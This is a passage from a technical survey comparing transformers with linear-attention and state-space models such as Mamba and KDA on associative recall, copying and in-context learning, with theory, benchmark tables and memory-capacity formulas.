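Okpekpe and Orvieto also found that Mamba can solve MQAR with one layer, whereas a one-layer transformer does no better than guessing. Adding a simple convolution to the transformer's layer let it solve the task, presumably because the convolution links each token to the one before it, as the short convolutions in linear-attention models do.

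The basic form of MQAR has since become too easy to be useful for ranking current models. In *Voltic* (2026), seven models scored above 99.8% on a version in which each pair appears three times before the query. *Voltic* also includes harder versions, in which the values can change or the value shown is wrong a quarter of the time.

### Token losses in linear-attention models

In November 2026 Lindqvist and Orvieto applied the AR-hit rule to four linear-attention models and a transformer. All five models had about 340 million parameters and the same surrounding structure. The researchers trained each model on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in contexts of 4,096 tokens. AR-hits made up 1.7% of the 16 million tokens in the test text. The researchers also measured how well each model predicted the second mention of a rare token, both when the word before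 it was the same as at the first mention and when it was different.

The softmax column gives losses in nats, and the other columns show how much higher or lower each model's loss was.

| Tokens | Number (rounded) | Softmax | KDA | Gated DeltaNet | DeltaNet | GLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not AR-hits | 15.7 million | 2.39 | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| AR-hits | 273,000 | 0.89 | +0.12 | +0.14 | +0.18 | +0.22 |
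| AR-hits, earlier pair 1–511 tokens back | 227,000 | 0.77 | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| AR-hits, 512 or more back | 46,000 | 1.45 | +0.33 | +0.39 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Rare token again, 512 or more back, new preceding token | 3,500 | 5.36 | +0.02 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Rare token again, 512 or more back, same preceding token | 3,200 | 2.41 | +0.52 | +0.63 | +0.66 | +0.85 |

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) shows most clearly how recall and average loss can diverge. Weighting its two differences by the share of tokens in each group gives

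0.983 × (−0.02) + 0.017 × 0.12 ≈ −0.018 nats

KDA therefore has a lower overall loss than the transformer, with a perplexity about 1.8% lower, even though it is worse at recall. Its higher loss on AR-hits adds only 0.002 nats to its average loss. That gap would have to be nearly ten times as large, about 1.16 nats, for the two models to have the same overall loss.

KDA's overall lead is less certain than its weakness at recall. The lead is about as large as the 0.02 nats that Kaplan and colleagues expected from a change of random seed. The models also differed slightly in parameter count, because KDA needs extra parameters for its separate decay factors for each row. Neither point gives much reason to doubt the gap of 0.33 nats on distant AR-hits, which the other three models share.

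The other three models had higher overall losses than the transformer. By the same arithmetic, AR-hits account for only roughly 7% of that gap for DeltaNet, 16% for GLA and 20% for Gated DeltaNet, far below the 82% of 2023. These percentages are approximate because the published losses are rounded. AR-hits were rarer in this text, and the gap on them was smaller, at 0.12 to 0.22 nats compared with 0.65 for a Hyena of similar size. Recall has improved, but the remaining problem is harder to see in the average loss.

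KDA's remaining deficit depends strongly on distance. The 17% of AR-hits whose earlier pair was 512 or more tokens back accounted for nearly half of its total deficit on AR-hits. The deficit also depends on the preceding word. When a rare token returned after 512 or more tokens, KDA's loss was 0.52 nats higher than the transformer's if the token followed the same word as before, but almost equal if it followed a new word. KDA did use the repeated word as a cue, but the transformer gained more from it. With the same preceding word, KDA's loss was 2.93 nats, about half its loss on rare tokens appearing for the first time.

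*Memory by Design* (2026) made a similar measurement on Wikipedia articles, counting pairs repeated within the last 1,024 tokens. Its new recurrent layers recalled more accurately than the Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 models they built on, but attention was the most accurate.

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) found a related pattern in much larger models, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo transformer and hybrid. The hybrid's loss was lower than the transformer's by 0.038 nats on content words, such as nouns and main verbs, and by 0.024 nats on function words. Its advantage nearly disappeared on tokens that completed a long repeated phrase. A quarter of the hybrid's layers use attention, which may be why it did not fall behind on those tokens. In development runs at 1 billion parameters, a model without any attention did worse on copied tokens than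 both the transformer and the hybrid.

### Questions and exact cues

A deficit on AR-hits doesn't always show up when someone asks the model a question. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their models documents followed by prompts from six standard tests. In four of the tests, the prompt is a question rephrased as an unfinished statement, and KDA averaged 30% correct and the transformer 29%. In the other two, the model has to give an item from the document when prompted with its label, such as a film's director, and KDA averaged 21% and the transformer 52%.

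The wording of the prompts may explain this. A label such as "Director:" usually appears in the document right before the answer, so the prompt repeats the words that precede the answer, while a question normally uses other words. To test this, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced each prompt with the four words that came just before the answer's first appearance in the document. For example, the TriviaQA prompt "The singer who played the Goblin King Jareth in the film 'Labyrinth' was" became "Goblin King (played by". In a further test, they changed the answer throughout the document, here from "David Bowie" to "Syrup Check", so that a model could not succeed by knowing the film.

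The accuracy figures below are for the 1,190 TriviaQA questions that suited these changes:

| Document | Prompt | Softmax | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 44.0% | 42.7% |
| Unchanged | Four preceding words | 83.6% | 69.8% |
| Answer replaced | Original | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Answer replaced | Four preceding words | 73.8% | 60.3% |

The two models perform almost equally except when the prompt repeats the exact words, where they differ by about 14 percentage points. Given only the four words and not the document, neither model got more than 7.2% right on any of the tests, so the gap reflects how well each model used the document.

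With the original prompt, both models probably failed mostly at working out which part of the document the question was about. If they seldom got as far as retrieving the answer, a difference in retrieval ability would have had little effect on their scores. When the answer in the document had been replaced, both models also gave the true answer from memory about as often as they did without the document. The substitutes were odd answers to the original question, which must have lowered the scores further.

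Longer documents widened the gap here too. With the four-word prompt on SQuAD, where the text averages about 300 tokens, the transformer scored 74% and KDA 64%. On Natural Questions, which averages about 1,800 tokens, the scores were 49% and 19%.

### Why 6.4% became 1.7%

Both teams used the same rule for AR-hits, but the share it picks out depends on the text and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). When Lindqvist and Orvieto switched from their 32,000-entry tokenizer to the 50,000-entry one that Arora and colleagues had used, the share in FineWeb-Edu rose from 1.7% to 2.4%. In the part of the Pile that is free of copyright restrictions, it rose from 3.8% to 4.3%, still about two percentage points below the original 6.4%. The remaining gap may come from the missing quarter of the Pile, which included large collections of books and subtitles, or from how each team estimated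 the frequency of pairs.

Some types of text repeat themselves far more than others. In another collection, Arora and colleagues found many repeated pairs in scientific papers, computer code and programming forums, where technical terms, citations and variable names recur. Weak recall therefore raises a model's average loss less on educational web pages than on code. If AR-hits made up 6.4% of the text and the loss differences between KDA and the transformer within each group stayed the same, KDA's overall lead would shrink from 0.018 to 0.011 nats.

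### What the AR-hit rule misses

The rule finds only exact repetitions. Arora and colleagues give the example of a text in which someone finds an iPhone too expensive and buys an Android phone instead. A later sentence begins "It was much", and the model should predict "cheaper". That prediction depends on recalling the earlier topic, but no pair of tokens repeats. The rule would also miss a synonym, or a surname that first appears after a first name and later after "Mr". The rare-token results suggest that fixed-state models do fairly well when only the preceding word changes, but they don't show how these models compare at recalling ideas.

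Conversely, some AR-hits may not need the context at all. The limit of 1,250 occurrences per 10 billion tokens corresponds to 1,875 in Lindqvist and Orvieto's training run, but to nearly 700,000 in a run of 5.5 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Olmo Hybrid's. A large model could easily memorise a pair that common, so applying the rule unchanged to such models would tend to understate differences in recall.

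AR-hits also include only the cases where repeating the earlier pair gives the right answer. If a text mentions Tim Rice and later Tim Cook, a model that predicts "Rice" after the second "Tim" is wrong, and that error is counted among the other tokens. A model that copies too readily would therefore score well on AR-hits but worse on other tokens. KDA's small advantage on other tokens could come partly from copying less, though neither team tested this.

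A large drop in loss on AR-hits can bring only a small improvement in answering from documents. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave AR-hits five times their normal weight late in KDA's training. The loss on AR-hits fell substantially, but average accuracy on the six tests with their original prompts rose only from 27.1% to 29.0%.

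## Copying and the limits of a fixed-size memory

Copying means reproducing a passage from the context exactly. It relies on the same kind of lookup as associative recall, but every token has to be right, so small error rates compound. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time, independently of the others, reproduces a 10-token string 90% of the time and a 300-token string 5% of the time. To copy 300 tokens correctly half the time, it needs 99.8% accuracy on each one. In practice errors aren't independent, because a wrong token becomes part of the cue for the next one.

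Copying random strings is useful for studying memory because no token in them helps to predict another. A model can therefore reproduce a string only by storing it, and the storage needed is easy to calculate.

### The counting argument

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit that applies to every fixed-state model, whatever its update rule. The model reads a random string, then a marker, and has to generate the string again. The proof has four steps:

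1. When the model reaches the marker, its memory holds everything it has kept from the string. A memory of b bits has at most 2^b different states.
2. From then on, the output depends only on that state. The state determines the first token, the state and that token determine the next state, and so on. (The model always outputs its most probable token.)
3. Each state therefore leads to a single output, so the model can produce at most 2^b different strings.
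4. With D possible tokens there are D^L strings of length L. If all are equally likely, the model copies correctly with a probability of at most 2^b / D^L.

For example, a model with 3 bits of memory has 8 possible memory states. There are 16 strings of four letters in which each letter is a or b, so the model can copy at most half of them. With five letters there are 32 strings, and it can copy at most a quarter.

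Jelassi and colleagues consider a more realistic memory of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each, or 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits, so this memory has room for 2,050 tokens. With one more token, the highest possible success rate drops to about 1 in 42,000, and each further token divides it by 50,000. To copy a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of size D at least half the time, a model needs at least L log₂ D − 1 bits, so its memory has to grow in proportion to the string's length.

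The limit applies only to the memory that changes with the input, so adding parameters or computation per token can't raise it. Even a model with enough memory may fail to use it.

### Retrieving a single item

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, proved that a model needs no less memory to return one item from a text than to copy the whole text, provided the question comes after the text. They used an argument about communication, because counting output strings doesn't work when the answer is a single token.

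Suppose one person runs the model on the text without knowing the question, then passes the model's memory to a second person, who enters the question and reads the answer. The second person can reuse the same memory to ask about every other item. If the model always answers correctly, the second person can recover all the items, so the memory must contain about as much information as all of them together.

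The result covers associative recall, finding the token at a given position, completing a repeated sequence, and deciding whether a token has occurred more than a given number of times. Writing out intermediate reasoning doesn't help, because the model generates it from the same memory. Transformers of constant size can do all four tasks.

Some problems need retrieval without appearing to. One example is deciding whether a list of connections between points forms a tree, a network with exactly one path between any two points. Wen and colleagues proved that this also requires memory proportional to the number of points. When they trained small models to reason through the problem step by step, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the number of points increased from 16 to 64.

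The theorem applies when texts grow faster than the model's memory. It doesn't rule out a fixed-state model retrieving from short texts. According to Wen and colleagues, the longest text such a model can handle is proportional in length to the size of its memory.

### How a two-layer transformer can copy

A transformer has enough memory to copy because its cache contains every token, but it still has to find its place in the source at each step. An induction head uses the latest token as its cue, which is ambiguous if that token occurs several times. Jelassi and colleagues designed a two-layer transformer that uses the last n tokens (an n-gram) instead.

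1. In the first layer, several heads average over recent tokens, each with a window of a different length. Combining two averages isolates a single token. For example, three times the average of the last three tokens, minus twice the average of the last two, leaves the token two places back. With the help of the feed-forward network, each position gets a key made of the n tokens before it, a value made of its own token, and a query made of the latest n tokens.
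2. In the second layer, one head compares the current query with all the keys. Only the token that followed the same n-gram in the source has a key that matches completely. The softmax gives it nearly all the weight, and the model outputs that token.
3. The new token joins the text, the query moves along by one, and the process repeats.

At the start of the copy, the model does not yet have a complete n-gram to match, so it finds the first n tokens by their distance from the marker.

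The construction assumes that no n-gram occurs twice in the source. In a random string of length L over an alphabet of D letters, the probability of a repeat is below L²/D^n. For 1,000 random letters from an alphabet of 26, this bound is 8.4% with n = 5 and 0.3% with n = 6. For a million letters, it is 0.7% with n = 10. The width of the network needs to grow only in proportion to n, so a modest increase in width allows much longer strings. The transformer still uses more memory to copy longer strings, because its cache grows with their length. Jelassi and colleagues show that the size of the cache is close to the minimum that copying requires.

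They also set the weights by hand, which proves that a transformer can copy this way but not that training will lead it to do so. To test whether it does, they trained a transformer to copy and then gave it strings in which they had repeated an n-gram. Its accuracy stayed about the same for repeats of up to four tokens and fell for repeats of five or more. Its results closely matched those of a perfect lookup based on 5-grams.

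### Learning to copy

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and a Mamba model, all with about 160 million parameters, to copy random letters. They also trained an LSTM with 40 million parameters, the largest they could get to work. On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformers, and the LSTM didn't learn the task at all. On strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed about 10 times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM needed about 100 times as many.

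The Mamba model had enough memory for the strings but was slow to learn how to store and retrieve them. A random letter takes 4.7 bits, so 300 letters take about 1,400 bits. The model had 24 layers with at least 1,024 channels each and 32 numbers per channel, so its memory held at least 786,000 numbers.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on strings of up to 50 letters until all of them copied perfectly, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than those in training. The transformers' accuracy fell more gradually, at a rate that depended on how they encoded position. A transformer with the position encoding from the two-layer construction copied almost perfectly up to 1,000 letters, though its training context held only 420 tokens. A thousand letters take only 4,700 bits,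 so Mamba again had enough memory, but the copying method it had learned did not generalize to longer strings.

The order of the input also mattered. In one task, the models had to find an n-gram in a string and give the tokens that followed it. When the n-gram came after the string, the fixed-state models did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When it came first, they had no trouble with longer strings and even did better than some of the transformers. A model that gets the n-gram first can keep it in memory, check the string for it, and ignore everything else. This is consistent with the proof by Wen and colleagues, which holds only if the model reads the text before the question.

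### Pretrained models and the phone book

Jelassi and colleagues then compared existing Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar sizes, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families had been trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. At a given size, Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity on the training data, so if Mamba copies less well, worse overall prediction can't be the reason.

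The researchers gave each model two copies of a passage of web text, followed by the passage's first word, and checked whether the model produced a third copy. The smallest Pythia model did far better than the largest Mamba model. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and Mamba models scored about the same on short passages, but Mamba's score fell faster as passages got longer. The SQuAD test used only 50 questions for each range of lengths, so it is weaker evidence.

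"Repeat After Me: Transformers are Better than State Space Models at Copying" introduced the phone-book test. The model reads a list of random names and numbers, such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777", followed by two example questions with answers, and has to give the number for another name. With 70 or more entries, the 410-million-parameter Pythia was more accurate than the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba.

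In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with larger models and stricter controls. They trained a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096. They compared the models by benchmark scores, not perplexity. On five standard tests the transformer averaged 67.9%, Mamba 68.1% and Mamba-2 68.6%, but both Mamba models scored well below the transformer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

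In the phone-book test, the transformer was right nearly 100% of the time up to 4,096 tokens. Both Mamba models began to make mistakes beyond about 500 tokens. More training helped only a little. After 3.5 trillion training tokens, Mamba-2 still couldn't give the numbers accurately once the phone book exceeded about 1,000 tokens.

The wrong answers tended to share several digits with the correct number, in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory". The models had stored something about each entry but not enough to reproduce it exactly. The score of such a model can depend heavily on whether the test counts correct digits or only fully correct numbers. If it gets each of ten digits right 80% of the time, it gives the whole number correctly only about 11% of the time.

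In a reversed version of the test, the prompt names the person before the phone book, so the model could in principle store one number and ignore the rest. Both Mamba models did better, but their accuracy still fell before the phone book reached 4,096 tokens. The small models that Jelassi and colleagues trained on this exact task had handled this order perfectly. The 8-billion-parameter models had been trained only on general text, and Waleffe and colleagues expected fine-tuning on phone books to help.

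### How many items a memory holds in practice

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained small models directly on MQAR to measure how much a fixed-size memory could hold if a model learned to use it well, which the phone-book results don't show. They used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and far more pairs than the models could retrieve.

Linear attention and DeltaNet correctly retrieved about one pair for every 32 entries in the memory. This ratio changed little when the researchers varied the width of linear-attention models from 32 to 512, the parameter count from 0.27 to 4.4 million and the number of heads from 1 to 16, as long as the memory stayed the same size. Accuracy declined smoothly with more pairs, as one would expect if stored items interfere with each other.

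With a vocabulary of 32,768, linear attention needed about 36 matrix entries per pair. Each layer of the team's 340-million-parameter language models has eight heads, each with a 128 × 128 matrix, for a total of 131,072 entries. At 36 entries per pair, a layer should hold about 3,600 pairs. To test this prediction, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers of that size on gradually longer lists, up to 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens. Of the 4,096 pairs, DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 (84%) and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018 (74%).

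This is more than the number of orthogonal keys, which is 128 per head, or 1,024 for all eight. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, explain how models exceed such limits. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly orthogonal, so a layer can give thousands of tokens keys that overlap only slightly. A query then returns the right value plus a small error from every other stored pair. Because some errors are positive and others negative, they partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of pairs. Retrieval succeeds as long as the right token scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

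For a simplified Mamba with a single layer, this reasoning leads to the formula

P(correct) ≈ Φ(√(ND / (aF + N)) − √(2 ln V))

where D is the width of the model, N the number of memory entries per dimension, F the number of stored pairs and V the size of the vocabulary. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. The constant a is 1 for a single query and about 1.25 for MQAR, in which the tokens after the list cause further interference. To keep the same accuracy, the memory has to grow in proportion to the number of pairs and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Koren and colleagues also proved that no fixed-state model can do better than this kind of growth, though a different design could improve the constant.

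The formula agrees well with the measurements by Lindqvist and Orvieto. Going from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens raises the logarithm by 15%, and the number of entries needed per pair rose by about 13%. For their large layer (D = 1,024, N = 128), with 4,096 pairs and a vocabulary of 32,000, the formula gives 85% for a = 1 and 67% for a = 1.25, and they measured 84% and 74%. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the formula describes neither the delta rule nor a layer with several heads.

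In experiments, Koren and colleagues found that the formula predicted the accuracy of simplified models well and that full Mamba models followed the same pattern, with a constant a about half as large. They trained each model several times and reported the best run, so the results show what a layer can learn rather than what it usually learns. The entries in different layers also added together, so a simplified model with four layers and 3 entries per dimension in each was as accurate as one with a single layer and 12 entries per dimension. Pretrained Mamba-2 models showed a similar trend when given lists of random eight-letter keys with five-digit values. Their accuracy fell as the lists got longer, and the largest model was the most accurate.

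Copying gave nearly the same rate as recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained small models to copy random tokens and found about one correct token for every 30 entries. They then trained six single-layer models with 131,072 entries to copy 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000:

| Model | Tokens correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3,743 | 91.4% |
| DeltaNet | 3,701 | 90.4% |
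| Gated DeltaNet | 3,605 | 88.0% |
| GLA, one decay factor per head | 3,428 | 83.7% |
| GLA, decay for each row | 2,738 | 66.8% |
| KDA | 1,988 | 48.5% |

Two features of this test made it easier than ordinary copying. The memory was frozen during the copy, so writing the copy couldn't overwrite the source. The models also received the correct previous tokens at every step, even after a mistake (teacher forcing). Without it, a model with 91.4% accuracy per token would have practically no chance of reproducing all 4,096 tokens.

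KDA came last here, although it was the best of the four linear-attention language models at recall in ordinary text. All six layers had the same amount of memory, but KDA learned to erase much of its own. In 44% of its key dimensions, stored information lost half its strength in less than one token. The same was true of 31% of the key dimensions in GLA with decay for each row. The two gated models with one decay factor per head learned to forget almost nothing. What the gates learn can therefore make a model's usable memory much smaller than its nominal size.

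Even the best of these layers recalls far less than the counting limit allows. At 16 bits per entry, a layer with 131,072 entries has room for about 140,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, nearly 40 times the 3,600 pairs it is predicted to recall.

The 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 had far more memory than that, with about a million entries in each of its 56 layers. A single layer could learn to retrieve more than 20,000 items at the rates measured in the small models, adjusted for the larger model's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Something other than memory size must therefore cause the model's mistakes on phone books of about 1,000 tokens.

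### From random strings to natural text

The counting argument also applies to natural text, but the limit is much looser. When some strings are more likely than others, a model with b bits of memory does best if it copies the 2^b most likely strings and fails on the rest. A random token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits to store. On ordinary web text, the transformer trained by Lindqvist and Orvieto had an average loss of about 2.4 nats, or 3.4 bits per token. A memory that stored only the information this transformer couldn't predict would hold more than four times as many tokens of natural text as random ones.

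Fixed-state models copy natural text better than random strings. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words of their web passages, both kinds of model got worse, but Mamba's performance dropped more, and the largest Mamba scored zero on strings of 300 tokens. The single-layer models in Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments also copied web text more accurately than random tokens.

It is less clear that they do so by predicting the text. Without the source, the single-layer copying models correctly guessed only 8% to 12% of the tokens in a passage, compared with 21% to 26% for similar models trained on language modelling. A simpler property of natural text, such as a few tokens being very common, may explain most of the benefit. The number of bits alone also doesn't determine how hard a string is to copy. Pretrained Mamba models copied random letters badly, though these take only 4.7 bits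 each, while a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters copied them almost perfectly.

Natural text also requires less memory than a phone book. Every phone-book entry is equally likely to be needed later, so the model has to store them all. In an article, an unusual name is more likely to matter later than a filler word, and a model with good gates could reserve its memory for such items. The reversed phone-book test suggests that the Mamba models of 2024 were not very good at choosing what to store, even when the prompt specified it.

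Whether memory size limits recall depends on the length of the text. If capacity adds up across layers in full language models as it did in the simplified Mamba, the 20 layers of the 340-million-parameter models could together retrieve about 73,000 items, far more than the 4,096 tokens in their training context. But these models fell behind the transformer on AR-hits even within that context, and the pretrained DeltaNet copied much less accurately than the transformer until it had extra training on copying, so something other than memory size holds them back at this length. In a text of a million tokens, memory size would limit them, because they could retrieve only about one token in fourteen.

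## In-context learning: several abilities under one name

In copying and recall tests, the answer appears word for word in the context. In-context learning is broader and covers any improvement at a task or at prediction that comes from material in the context, without a change to the weights. The right answer may not appear in the context. A drop in loss over the course of the context reflects all forms of in-context learning at once, but they require different abilities.

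| Ability | Example | What the model needs from the context |
|---|---|---|
| Using worked examples of a familiar task | Three English sentences with French translations, then a fourth English sentence | Which task is meant |
| Inferring a new function | Inputs and outputs of an unknown formula, then a new input | A summary of all the examples |
| Inferring a new grammar | Strings produced by unknown rules, then the start of another string | What followed similar symbols earlier |
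| Following an answer format | A question with four lettered options | The letter next to the right option |

Worked examples often do little more than identify a task. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task retrieval, where the examples point the model to a task it learned in training, from task learning, where the model has to work out something new. Task retrieval draws on the weights and needs very little information from the context, since picking one task out of a million takes only about 20 bits. For example, a few translated sentences can prompt a model to translate, although they contain almost none of the vocabulary it will need.

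### Learning a function from examples

In a simple case of task learning, each input x is a list of numbers and the output is y = w · x, with new hidden weights w in every prompt. The standard way to estimate w is least squares:

ŵ = (Σ x_i x_i^T)^(−1) Σ x_i y_i

If the inputs are single numbers and the examples are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), the sums are 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and 2 + 8 + 18 = 28, so ŵ = 28/14 = 2. With inputs of 20 numbers, the first sum is a 20 × 20 table and the second is a list of 20 numbers, however many examples there are. A model can update both sums with each example and then discard it, so the task needs no retrieval. The second sum has the same form as the key-value memory of linear attention.

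Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, trained transformers, Mamba and older state-space models from scratch on nine tasks, most of them of this kind. The largest models had about 90 million parameters. The researchers compared architectures at equal training compute:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, sparse linear regression, imitating a small neural network | About equal |
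| The same with intermediate steps shown | About equal |
| Decision trees | Transformer better |
| Regression with varied misleading examples | Transformer better |
| Regression in which 90% of examples are one identical dummy | Mamba better |
| Sparse parity | Mamba solves it, transformer guesses |
| Recall of random vectors | Transformer solves it, Mamba fails |

In sparse parity, each input is a list of ten entries, each +1 or −1, and the output is the product of two of them, which the model has to identify from examples. Each example rules out about half of the wrong pairs, and only 45 pairs are possible, so a handful of examples is normally enough. Keeping track of which pairs remain possible takes 45 bits. Mamba learned the task with two layers, while transformers with up to 24 layers did no better than chance after a million training steps. A transformer that began with a Mamba block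 learned it almost as efficiently as Mamba did.

The vector test was a version of MQAR with 32 pairs of random vectors. Mamba's squared error stayed above 0.1 in every setting, while the transformers' came close to zero. Park and colleagues attribute this gap to Mamba's compressed memory, though the memory's size alone may not explain it. If the models had the dimensions used in the paper's compute estimates, each Mamba block could hold at least 2,048 numbers, more than the 1,280 in the 32 pairs.

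These experiments may also understate Mamba's ability. When the researchers repeated the linear regression experiment with the optimizer and learning-rate schedule typically used to train large language models, Mamba improved considerably more than the transformer.

Later theory supports the finding that fixed-state models can learn functions from examples. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) studies functions that depend on the input only through one hidden direction. It proves that a simplified Mamba, trained by gradient descent, needs about as many examples in the prompt to learn such a function as a softmax transformer does.

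In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) explain why the results vary so much between tasks. They extend linear regression so that an output may depend on an input from earlier in the sequence. A model then has to

- pair each output with the input that produced it;
- combine these pairs into a running estimate of w;
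- find the earlier input to which it should apply the estimate next.

Ordinary linear regression tests only the running estimate. Arda and colleagues measure regret, the total squared error over the whole sequence in excess of the best possible predictor's. One-layer state-space models with fixed decay reach the lowest regret possible for any model that weights examples only by age. One-layer linear attention over a window of recent tokens does slightly worse. If the relevant input is always the same number of steps back, state-space models match attention's rate of regret with less memory.

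The advantage reverses when the model has to find the input by its content. In that case, a state-space model needs to be exponentially wider than a softmax transformer to reach the same rate of regret. The analysis includes state-space models that use the delta rule, so the result is relevant to newer designs as well as Mamba. It concerns what the architectures can represent, not what they learn, but experiments with Mamba-2 and Llama-type transformers were consistent with it.

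### Inferring a grammar

Grammar inference depends more on lookup. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RegBench, a test in which random machines generate strings of symbols. Each machine has 4 to 12 states. In each state, it prints one of up to four equally likely symbols, and that symbol determines the next state. The model reads 10 to 20 strings from one machine, about 382 symbols in total, and predicts each next symbol. None of the test machines appear in training.

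A prediction counts as correct if the model's most probable symbol is one the machine could print next. A stricter measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. If the machine prints a or b with equal probability and the model assigns probability 1 to a, the prediction is correct but the distance is 0.5.

The table shows results for models trained on 2,500 problems. RetNet is a linear-attention model with a constant decay factor. The last column comes from separate language models with the same architectures, each with 340 million parameters and trained on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text.

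| Architecture | RegBench accuracy | Distance from true probabilities | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.6% | 0.203 | 16.96 |
| RetNet | 80.0% | 0.392 | 16.55 |
| GLA | 52.6% | 0.624 | 15.65 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. GLA predicted ordinary text better than the transformer by 0.08 nats, a large margin in this literature, but was by far the worst at inferring a grammar. The two sets of results come from different models, so the table compares what the architectures learn from each kind of data rather than two skills of one trained model.

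Memory size can't explain GLA's failure. The alphabet has at most 18 symbols, so a model could store the full 382-symbol sequence in about 1,600 bits. Training matters more, since most of the other architectures did worse than simple counting methods until they had very large training sets.

Akyürek and colleagues found that the transformers had learned a form of counting. Two early layers each attended to the previous token, which gave every position a record of the two symbols before it. A later head attended to every symbol that had followed the current pair. If "n h" had occurred three times earlier, followed twice by x and once by y, the head would output two parts x and one part y. This n-gram head is an induction head that matches two symbols instead of one. Inferring a grammar can therefore be largely a matter of retrieval, though the model has to retrieve and average many matches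 instead of finding one.

Over the first 100 symbols, the transformer's predictions were closer to those of a three-symbol counting model (a distance of 0.21) than to the true probabilities (0.36), so it did not seem to reconstruct the machine itself.

To test whether the fixed-state models did worse because they lacked this lookup, the researchers inserted n-gram heads with hard-wired matching. A head that matched one symbol raised GLA's accuracy from 52.6% to 81.9%. Adding heads for two and three symbols raised it to 94.6%, above the unmodified transformer. On ordinary text, similar heads reduced GLA's perplexity from 15.65 to 15.24 and the transformer's from 16.96 to 15.82, so even the transformer hadn't fully learned this lookup from its training text. The heads need a record of earlier sequences that grows with the text, so the modified GLA is no longer a pure fixed-state model.

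Recognising a familiar grammar gives a different ranking. Park and colleagues tested models on RegBench and on GINC, an artificial language whose underlying grammars all occur in training:

| Architecture | GINC accuracy | RegBench accuracy, 15 passes over the training data | RegBench accuracy, 120 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 96.4% | 51.0% | 73.5% |
| Mamba | 87.1% | 69.4% | 87.8% |
| Transformer | 84.2% | 92.6% | 98.9% |

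The LSTM was best at recognising known grammars but worst at inferring new ones. More training cut Mamba's deficit on RegBench from 23 points to 11.

On GINC, the transformer had a lower perplexity than Mamba, 4.14 against 4.57, but Mamba was slightly more accurate, by less than the margin of error. For RegBench, Park and colleagues report perplexities as low as 1.01, which can't be ordinary next-symbol perplexities. Most states allow several equally likely symbols, so even someone who knew the machine generating them would have a perplexity of roughly 2.2.

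### Worked examples in language models

Models trained on ordinary text give mixed results when a prompt contains worked examples. In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) found that Mamba closely matched transformers on a range of language tasks. Waleffe and colleagues found a clear gap on TREC, where models classify questions by type after seeing many classified examples. After 3.5 trillion training tokens, their 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 scored 54% and the transformer 68%. However, the prompts averaged 7,100 tokens and the models had trained on sequences of 4,096, so the gap may partly reflect how well each model handles inputs longer than those it was trained on.

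Models with similar scores can also differ internally, as *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2026) found when it compared recent transformers, state-space models and hybrids on tasks that require knowledge. Function vectors, which are internal representations of a task, formed mainly in attention layers and Mamba layers. The researchers suspect that Mamba-2 uses some other mechanism. Function vectors mattered more when the answer came from training than from the context, which fits the view that many worked examples identify a task the model already knows.

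### Answering with a letter

The multiple-choice exam MMLU covers 57 subjects and usually comes with five solved questions in the prompt. It tests knowledge, but its format adds another task. To separate the two, Waleffe and colleagues gave the exam to their 8-billion-parameter models in three formats. In the standard format, the prompt lists four options and the model answers with a letter. In the second, the prompt lists the options but the model must give the full text of the answer. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability.

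These are the accuracies after 1.1 trillion training tokens, where guessing gives 25%:

| Format | Solved examples | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options listed, answer by letter | 0 | 38.3% | 28.6% | 28.9% |
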